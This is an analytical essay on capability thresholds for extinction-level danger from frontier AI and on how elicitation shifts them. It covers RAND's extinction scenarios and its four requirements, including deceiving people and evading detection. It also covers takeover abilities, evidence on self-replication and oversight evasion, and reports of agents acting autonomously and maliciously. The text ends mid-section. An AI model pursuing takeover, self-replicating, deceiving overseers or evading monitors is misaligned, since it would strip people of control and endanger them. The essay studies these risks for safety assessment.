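# Capability thresholds for extinction-level danger from frontier AI models, and how elicitation moves them

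## Capability, threshold and elicitation

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which people judge an AI model dangerous enough to require a set response, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Developers write thresholds for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and research that AI systems carry out on their own. The most serious danger is human extinction, meaning here that no human population able to recover survives. Somebody could use a model to cause this, or the model could cause it by its own actions. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) named extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI development. They acknowledged that experts disagree about exactly how such risks would arise and how to manage them.

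A threshold has to be tied to something measurable, but a model's ability varies with the instructions, tools, computing time and extra training people give it. Researchers call the work of adjusting these to bring out a model's abilities elicitation. A threshold that ignores elicitation may be set at the wrong level, perhaps by a lot.

### What a frontier model is

The term "frontier model" has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that some people define it by capability relative to the best current models, some add a judgement about severe risk, some use the amount of computation spent on training, and some call the term hype. The safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 used a relative definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and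 Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no fixed limit on size or training, and adds that the boundary moves with tools, permissions and operating environment. A relative definition is awkward for assessing danger, because a model drops out of the category when better ones arrive but keeps all its capabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model in stages. The first is pre-training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, until the model captures the patterns in a very large body of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which changes the weights again. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, or reward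 it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct sum.

Inference, or running the finished model, does not change its weights, but the amount of computation used for each answer and the software around the model can vary. A reasoning system works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and computation during inference, whereas earlier ones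 came largely from bigger models and training runs, so a good part of what a model can do now comes after pre-training ends.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

When people call a model dangerous, they often conflate capability, propensity, safeguards and risk. A chess program can illustrate the differences. Its capability is how well it can play. Its propensity is how it tends to play, such as trading queens early. A safeguard might be a setting that disables the app during tournaments. The risk is the chance that someone cheats with it, combined with how much harm the cheating would do.

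The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This definition is hard to apply mainly because results depend on those conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, a failed test is weak evidence that the system lacks the capability, since a clumsy prompt or a missing tool may have caused the failure.

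*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts a similar idea into symbols. Let m(q, p) be the model's score on a query q under a prompt p. The model has the capability if

E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ

where the average E runs over a range of similar queries and prompts, τ is a baseline, and small changes of wording do not upset the result. The paper then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. For everyday purposes an average over prompts is sensible. For danger it looks like the wrong quantity, because a person bent on harm does not pick prompts at random. That person keeps whichever works best, so the figure to compare with τ lies nearer to the maximum over p than to the average.

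*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from what it can do. The two are hard to separate in a test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity produced predictable differences in scores. A low score may therefore reflect a system's propensities as much as the limits of its capability. Alignment, in the sense of a model using its abilities in line with human intentions, is itself a propensity. It matters most when the model acts on its own initiative, because when a person misuses the model, the intention comes from that person.

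Safeguards such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use hide capabilities without removing them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that ordinary safety training masks abilities that even people with few resources could currently reach. It describes keeping versions with reduced restrictions solely for testing as good practice. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), similarly defines "model" for risk assessment to include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, as well as the versions in wide use.

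Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and it depends heavily on factors outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that estimating risk from a test result requires knowing how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to pursue it and how often they would succeed in real conditions. The same weights can also pose quite different risks behind a monitored service than as a public download, which nobody can recall. This is why a capability threshold, which specifies an ability, differs from a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm whatever ability causes it. Most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds. A typical one is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

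### One model, several scores

METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gave several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 195 tasks. Most were harmless, such as solving programming puzzles, building a small web server, fixing a faulty one and making rough numerical estimates. Each version first worked inside a simple scaffold that let it run commands and programs. The base model, given a short prompt with a worked example, completed 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points). The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30% (±6). METR then gave the same version tools for editing files and browsing the web, and added a specially trained copy of the model that rated eight possible actions at each step so that the software could choose the best. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

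| What METR ran | Weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold | As pre-training left them | 5% |
| June 2023 version, simple scaffold | Changed by post-training | 30% |
| June 2023 version, best scaffold | Unchanged, plus a copy trained to rate actions | 38% |

METR likened the gain from post-training to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, with GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this comparison matters more than the numbers. The measured gaps may be too wide, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score is probably too low, and because METR picked tasks on which agents of this strength would show a difference. The gaps may also be too narrow, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service and left several obvious techniques untried. A poor scaffold can also lower a score.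 AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two well-known open-source scaffolds, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

METR was doing elicitation here, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, computing time or fine-tuning. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test recorded and what it would have recorded with full elicitation. Full elicitation means getting the best performance possible within a stated budget of money, skill, time and data. Someone who had tested only the base version of GPT-4 would have recorded 5% and missed at least 25 percentage points.

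The definition of latent capability has to include a budget for elicitation, because with enough data and computing power, fine-tuning gradually becomes building a new and stronger model. The budget should also be set for a particular actor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what potential misusers could do. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources. A model may have a small elicitation gap for a lone amateur and a large one for a well-funded laboratory.

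Uplift is narrower than capability. It is the increase in a person's chance of success at a task from using the model rather than other available means. If 20 novices in 100 can set up a web server with a search engine, and 50 in 100 can do it with a model as well, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A model could answer every question in an expert examination and still give little uplift if the answers were easy to find without it. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with a control group who have only the ordinary resources. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these trials remove obstacles a real attacker would face, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and often materials and a laboratory. Small trials can also miss a real effect, so a negative result does not prove that there is no uplift.

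### The two forms of the question

Extinction-level danger has two thresholds. The as-tested threshold is the scale at which an ordinary test first shows the dangerous capability. The fully elicited threshold is the scale at which that capability is first available to someone who gets the most out of the model, even if ordinary tests don't yet show it.

If the test is valid, the threshold under full elicitation cannot be higher than the threshold under ordinary testing. Let T(s) be the score that an ordinary test gives a model of scale s, F(s) its score under full elicitation, and d the dangerous level. The ordinary test is one way of running the model that fits any reasonable budget, and full elicitation uses the best such way, so F(s) ≥ T(s) at every scale. Wherever T(s) reaches d, F(s) does too, so the smallest scale at which F reaches d is no larger than the smallest scale at which T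 does. This holds even if larger models are not always better. If 20% had been the dangerous level on METR's tasks, a tester using the base model would have judged GPT-4 safe, although the post-trained version, with the same pre-training, scored well above 20%.

Much depends on whether the test is valid. If the training data contained the test questions, or the test is easier than the job it stands for, T comes out too high. An ordinary test can then signal danger at a scale where even full elicitation would not produce the dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A single test can suffer from both weak validity, which can make its score too high, and weak elicitation, which makes it too low.

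Testers can observe the as-tested threshold, but they can only approximate the fully elicited one because they cannot prove that no better prompt or tool exists. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reached much the same conclusion.

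*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 arithmetic operations of training when the model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 when it can reason at length or sample many answers. The fully elicited threshold would then be a hundred times lower. These figures illustrate an argument and are not measurements.

They also assume that "scale" means training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) spent on training a model. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and nothing done to the model at run time changes it, which helps explain its appeal to lawmakers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers use a compute figure to decide which models need a full assessment, with exceptions for specialised models. But compute is an input, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls such inputs "only a proxy" for capability, giving pre-training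 compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring gains from elicitation in terms of training compute. They score a model trained with compute C after adding an enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt, then estimate C′, the training compute the plain model would have needed to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the gain is 5, and stays at 5 across the range of training compute, a model with the enhancement needs only a fifth of the training compute to reach a given ability. A constant gain is a strong assumption. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, typically helps larger models more, and that many enhancements improve one domain while extra training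 compute tends to improve all of them.

Scale can also mean a benchmark score, which is the result on a standard set of tasks, or task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest work the model completes with a given reliability. Both are closer to ability than compute is, but unlike compute, both change with elicitation. A better scaffold lengthens the tasks a model can finish and may also raise its dangerous capability, so the model can appear to move up the scale when its weights have not changed. Anyone who states a threshold in points or hours therefore has to say how they ran the model to measure it.

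## What human extinction would require

A developer must establish what extinction would take before it can say how capable a model must be to threaten it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological definition, under which humanity is extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some people alive would not meet this definition.

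A threshold should use a slightly looser definition of extinction, based on whether a population able to recover survives. If only forty elderly people were left alive on an island, humanity would not strictly be extinct, but it would be within a few decades, and a safety rule should not treat this as a lesser outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that cannot reproduce from completed extinction, because concluding that one will lead to the other requires assumptions about biology, remaining technology and possible interventions. That caution is reasonable, but it makes little difference to whether a model is too dangerous to release.

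### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Civilisation could collapse without anything close to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe collapse as a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain today's global civilisation, but they give no numerical cut-off. A collapse is irreversible if the survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild. Failure to rebuild by a particular date doesn't prove that they have permanently lost it.

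Loss of control is different again, since it need not kill anyone. Gruetzemacher (2026) defines it, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. Sienicki and Sienicki write about a more extreme case, permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

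Writers on existential risk often put several of these outcomes under one heading. As Sienicki and Sienicki recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers both the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and any severe, lasting loss of its potential. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise treated extinction as one threat within a larger family. These definitions are mostly broader than extinction, but arguably narrower in one respect. If humans died out and machines or altered descendants carried on a flourishing civilisation, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but "Earth-originating intelligent life" would have survived. Seth Baum and colleagues allowed for such successors in their 2019 work on the long-term paths civilisation might take.

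*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes human extinction as the outcome to prevent. It also argues that an AI system might conceivably cause extinction without human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, so a capability threshold for extinction-level danger need not require either.

Surveys and forecasts use even looser wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked researchers at top AI conferences about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Someone who answered yes might have been thinking of extinction, a permanent dictatorship, or a war that killed half the world's people. The same paper quotes Yoshua Bengio on the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on something going badly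 wrong "on the scale of human civilization". People sometimes read answers like these as odds of extinction, but the wording does not support that. A forecast's end date also matters, since a forecast of extinction by 2100 would be wrong if a few survivors remained then and the last of them died in 2110.

### RAND's three scenarios

People who argue about AI and extinction often don't specify how extinction would happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to AI development, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, had already tried to work out specific scenarios in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

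Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained its design in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The researchers then tried to disprove this by working through scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

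A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three would not establish it. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively," a merely plausible scenario would not refute it.

**Nuclear war.** Vermeer's team thought nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads, he wrote, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People are too dispersed for the warheads to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The war would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, but this is only weak evidence that people would survive, because nobody knows how much ash humanity could withstand.

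The report also found no plausible way for an AI system to overcome existing constraints, and so argued that one could not get that far. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report limited this finding to "at present" and credited strict safeguards in command and control systems. The finding could stop being true if governments put AI models into the chain of decision, because those safeguards would then offer less protection. The argument from physical limits would still hold.

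Not everyone accepts the physical argument. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a Lancet commission on threats to health found that nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI have "extinction potential" this century, though with low likelihood. The commission pointed to famine, which would reach regions far from the fighting. Famine in every region is a good reason to expect deaths everywhere, but neither that nor a finding of "potential" settles whether anyone would survive, which was the RAND test.

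**Pathogens.** The team was less reassuring here. Vermeer wrote that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main limit was that some communities would isolate themselves, and extinction would then require a way to reach them. The report was more guarded than the magazine article. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

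**Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that have a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred megatons of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. Vermeer called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but could not see clearly what AI would contribute to it.

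The hypothesis held up less well than the news coverage suggested. The study found one method that would be physically sufficient, though AI's role in it is unclear, and could not rule out another in which AI's role is clearer. AI's role is what matters for a capability threshold, because if a few determined people could carry out a method just as easily without a model, the model gives them no uplift, however terrible the method.

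### Why the last survivors are the hard part

Take a world population N of about 8.2 billion. If a catastrophe kills a share L of them, the number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − L)

Vermeer gives "a few thousand" as a minimal population that could eventually revive the species. Taking that as 3,000, the share a catastrophe would have to kill is

L = 1 − 3,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99996%

| Share killed | Survivors |
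|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.99996% | about 3,000 |

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 820,000 survivors, more than 270 times the minimal population of 3,000. Reducing the survivors to 3,000 would require only about one more death for every 10,000 people alive at the start, but those additional deaths may be much harder to cause. Each further 9 in the percentage killed cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten. Getting from 8.2 billion people to 3,000 takes about six and a half such cuts, and a 99.99% death rate accounts for only four of them.

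The exact minimum population needed for recovery barely changes the share of people who would have to die. That share would be about 99.9999% if the species needed 10,000 people to recover, and about 99.99999% if it needed 1,000. The table assumes that survivors can find each other, which may be optimistic. If one person in 10,000 survived, about 800,000 people would be left worldwide, with about 1,000 in a city of ten million but only one in a town of 10,000. People that scattered would not form a single population, and the number who could rebuild anything might be much smaller.

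Real survivors would probably not be scattered evenly, though, which is what makes extinction difficult to cause. The share of people killed is the share the hazard reaches multiplied by the share it kills among those it reaches. Even a hazard that killed everyone it reached would have to reach all but 3,000 people on Earth, so it would fail if it missed one isolated community of several thousand. Those who survived the first wave would tend to be the hardest to reach, because they were remote, took shelter early, or depended little on outside supplies. Further waves of the same hazard would therefore be less effective against them than the first was against everyone else.

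Killing the last survivors would be the hardest part of causing extinction, and an attacker would also have fewer means of doing it, because power stations and data centres would be losing their staff. According to the RAND report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Extreme greenhouse gases are an exception, and I think this explains why that scenario came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis.

 

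Heat on that scale leaves people nowhere to live, so it would kill even isolated groups without anyone having to find them.

Extinction is easier to cause than the table implies, for two reasons. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon thought that a capable adversary might realistically combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill 99.99996% of people. They also warned that a viable group of survivors could still die out later, because a small population without modern society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A catastrophe that left 50,000 people alive might therefore cause extinction decades or centuries later. Nobody can reliably estimate that chance, which would depend heavily on where the survivors were and what they had saved.

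### The four requirements, and who has to meet them

From the three scenarios, the RAND team drew up four things an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive and operate without humans to maintain it.

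Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the attempt would fail without all four, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This argument is about an AI system that pursues extinction on its own, and it would change considerably if a person gave the system that goal.

Of the requirements for extinction, the objective is the easiest for a person to supply. According to the report, extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that actor could be a human. The model then only has to follow that person's instructions, even if it has no harmful goal of its own. It might do so because it has no safeguards or because the person has bypassed them. Very few people want everyone, including themselves, to die, which is a real protection, but tests of a model can't measure it.

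Extinction would still require physical control, but people could exercise it instead of the model. In the pathogen scenario, AI would need either human help or generally capable robots, according to the RAND report. A group with its own facilities would already supply the human help. The Los Angeles Times points out that the report still pictured humans, not an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out such an attack. Robots could remove the need for human help. A separate RAND paper on robotics raised the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

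A conspiracy has to stay hidden whether or not a model is involved, but how much persuasion it needs depends on its size. A few people who already agree need none. Making hundreds of megatons of a gas would take a large workforce and years of hiding what the factories were for. A model that was bad at deceiving people could therefore still be dangerous in the hands of a small group, but it would be less useful for an industrial-scale project.

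The fourth requirement, survival without human support, depends most on the method. A model that only gives advice doesn't need to keep running afterwards. Gases that stay in the air for centuries also need no further attention. With a pathogen, people or machines would have to attack the isolated communities, and human attackers would have to stay alive and organised while society collapsed. If they couldn't, machines that could run without people would have to take over, and the fourth requirement would apply in full.

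When a person or group supplies the objective, the four requirements apply to them and the model together. The model may need to meet only one requirement, or none, while contributing knowledge they lack. If a developer found that a model failed all four, that would be good evidence that it could not exterminate humanity by itself, but much weaker evidence that a capable group could not do so with its help.

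### Gaining control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, argued that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold. It said that people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want and instead use enough force to end resistance. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01% of the population, compared with the 99.99996% in the calculation above. The Observatory argued that once an AI system, or a group of people using one, had taken control, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed it chose.

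The Observatory also asked why a system much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to the methods they had thought of. This is a fair criticism of the study's scope, because the hypothesis covered any tools AI might have, but the team examined three.

The Rotterdam figure counts only the dead of one bombing, not those killed in the rest of the fighting. The Dutch surrendered as much because an army was already in the country and able to occupy it as because of the bombing itself. The occupation ended after five years, with a great deal of outside help. An AI system that took control of the whole world would face no outside rescuers, but it would have to keep control for as long as its plans required. The example shows that gaining control can require very few deaths, but it doesn't show how much capability that takes.

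The disagreement is easier to see if the probability of extinction is split in two. Let E be extinction caused by AI, and C the event that an AI system first gains lasting control. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

The Observatory's argument is about the first product, while RAND's scenarios mostly concern the second, in which people are still free to resist, isolate themselves and shut things down.

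RAND asks a narrower question, but its four requirements are still a reasonable list of things to test for, even if gaining control comes first. Anyone who had control and wanted extinction would still have to kill the last few thousand people or make the planet uninhabitable. Gaining control would also require some of the same abilities, especially command of physical systems and skill at persuading people.

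But control would weaken most of the obstacles that RAND relied on. A system in charge would have no need to hide. It could keep people maintaining its hardware until it had machines to replace them, and it would have time to look for isolated communities. Even RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident becomes doubtful. RAND argued that nobody could unintentionally release gases on the necessary scale, because doing so would require hiding the work from human observers. If those observers had no power to stop it, a system might ruin the climate as a by-product of something else. That is speculation, but it follows from the reason RAND gave.

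The Observatory's argument also has a gap, in the step from control to extinction. P(E given C) could be high or low, because a system in control might have no reason to kill people and might have reasons to keep them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist on separate arguments for disempowerment and extinction, since evidence for one does not establish the other. Still, if control were permanent, people could no longer affect whether extinction followed. The sensible threshold for systems that act alone would therefore be the ability to take lasting control, since a safety rule that waited until a model could kill everyone would come too late.

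That threshold is lower but harder to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

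## The model as a tool, as an agent and as a builder of stronger models

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and it hurts nobody until a person or another program acts on what it produces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) borrows terms from safety engineering to describe this. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and an event, such as the release of a weapon, turns the hazard into injuries and deaths. Chin treats a model's abilities as the hazard, because the same knowledge of biology can serve medical research or an attack.

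Unlike explosives, a model running in a scaffold can act by itself, and it can also help to make a more dangerous model. So a model can contribute to mass killing in three roles. As a tool, it helps people who already intend the killing. As an agent, it pursues a harmful course itself. As a builder, it speeds up the development of a successor that could do either.

| Role | Abilities the model needs | What has to come from outside | What a test of the model can observe |
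|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Expert knowledge, planning, spotting a user's mistakes | People who want mass death, with money, materials and somewhere to work | Its answers and plans, and how much better people do with it |
| Agent | Long-range planning, persuasion, hacking, earning money, copying itself, evading oversight | Computing power, access to real systems, and people or robots to do physical work | Each skill in simulation, and behaviour in staged situations |
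| Builder | Research and engineering on AI systems | Computing power, data, existing software and time | Results on research tasks, and how far it speeds up staff |

### Helping people who intend mass killing

How much a model's advice helps an attacker depends on what was stopping the attacker before. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, separates weapons whose cost comes mostly from technical expertise from those whose cost comes from materials and industry. It puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in the first group. Nuclear weapons belong in the second, because an attacker with perfect advice would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

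A little arithmetic shows why AI labour matters so much more for one kind than for the other. Let k be the chance that a group has the know-how for a weapon, and m the chance that it can get the materials and industrial capacity. If it needs both, and the two are independent, its chance of success is

P = k × m

A perfect adviser raises k to 1, so P can never rise above m. As an invented example, suppose a group has k = 0.02. If m is 0.5, perfect advice takes the group from a 1% chance to a 50% chance. If m is 0.0001, the same advice takes it from 0.0002% to 0.01%. Both are fiftyfold increases, but only the first should cause much worry. The formula also treats m as fixed, whereas a model that could do more than advise, such as by designing cheaper processes or running a business, would raise m too.

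The post's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. The post attributes the failures to poor understanding and claims that technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". This claim is a guess, because much laboratory skill comes from practice and nobody can rerun the cult's attempts with a better adviser.

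Trials with non-experts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provide some direct evidence on advice. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for one dangerous kind of virology work than the internet alone did. Without the starting rate, this ratio gives little indication of the uplift in percentage points, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out, although Transformer reports that novices in the institute's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help.

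Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* places biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term, autonomous drones and faster weapons research later, and advanced nuclear arms and orbital weapons last. This order fits the expertise argument but is weak evidence for it, because Martin admits that the survey's scores for disaster scenarios rest on intuition.

The weapon most dangerous to humanity as a whole may not be the one a model's advice helps with most. Industrial capacity is an extreme constraint on RAND's greenhouse gas scenario. Pathogens need far less industry, but they might leave isolated communities alive. A model could therefore greatly help someone kill millions while adding little to the chance of extinction.

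Developers can test a model's advice fairly well by questioning the model and running trials with volunteers, but they can't learn from these tests whether any likely attacker has a laboratory.

### Pursuing a harmful course itself

An agent has to do for itself most of what a human user would otherwise do. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the language models of the time with the abilities that theorists thought an AI system would need to take over the world. Six of them came from Bostrom's 2014 work:

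1. intelligence amplification, or increasing its own abilities, for instance by rewriting its code or getting more computing power;
2. strategizing, or planning towards distant goals against intelligent opposition;
3. social manipulation, or getting people to help, knowingly or not;
4. hacking;
5. technology research, including surveillance and military technology;
6. economic productivity, which brings in money and can make human workers unnecessary.

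Baum added a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, and put the risk R of a takeover catastrophe as

R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the probability that the system could take over, which depends on the six abilities, and P_K is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results, given that it could. Baum warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient, though he found it hard to imagine a takeover without strategizing.

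In 2024 Baum judged P_T low, "perhaps very low". Models showed some promise at manipulation and economic work but planned badly. For example, GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. People were using models as tools for hacking and research, but this is very different from a model doing either for its own ends. Baum also noted that models leading cutting-edge AI research themselves would be a much bigger concern, though they weren't doing so at the time.

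Parts of Baum's assessment of the models quickly became outdated, though his list has held up better. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cites METR's estimates of the length of task that models complete about half the time, which rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Completing a long software task is different from outwitting an opponent, but the claim that models can barely plan no longer holds.

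He also described two routes to takeover, which require different tests. On the rapid route, a single system gains enormous abilities and overpowers everyone. On the gradual route, firms hand more and more of the economy to many AI systems until nobody can remove them without disaster, and people lose the means to support themselves. Systems could gain this position by being useful, so a tester looking for hacking and deceit might find neither.

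*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality of the test evidence in 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. The studies covered eight properties, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each test measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and isn't a probability. Most of the eight properties got the same label. No study did well on carrying over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that none responsibly could, since a fully realistic test of whether a model escapes would have to let it try.

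Such verdicts can go out of date quickly, as they did for replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for it "speculative" because the two studies they had gave conflicting results. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could break into computers and copy themselves without human help. The paper distinguishes people who deliberately release self-copying agents from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, so replication is relevant to the model both as a tool and as an agent.

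An agent also has to survive after it has copied itself. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a forum post, proposed a danger threshold based on whether a system could earn money, buy computing power with it, run more copies, adapt to obstacles, and either stay hidden or hold off serious attempts to shut it down. The post describes this threshold as hard to apply consistently and suggests approximating it with concrete tasks. UK AISI took a similar approach in RepliBench, a set of tests of the component skills of replication. A model that fails any of the tasks probably can't replicate, provided the elicitation was good, but one that passes them all might still fail at the whole job. UK AISI found several of the skills improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments.

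Capability alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a score near zero on any of them makes the product low. The products correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often the models completed a harmful objective undetected in simulations, and models with similar capabilities had quite different failure rates. Some of that correlation was expected, because Huang and colleagues built the simulations around the same three traits. Their result still supports treating P_T and P_K separately. It also means that a change in training could make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

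### Doing without people

In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, mines and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The systems would have to repair their buildings and power supply, mine raw materials, make chips, and invent replacements for whatever ran out.

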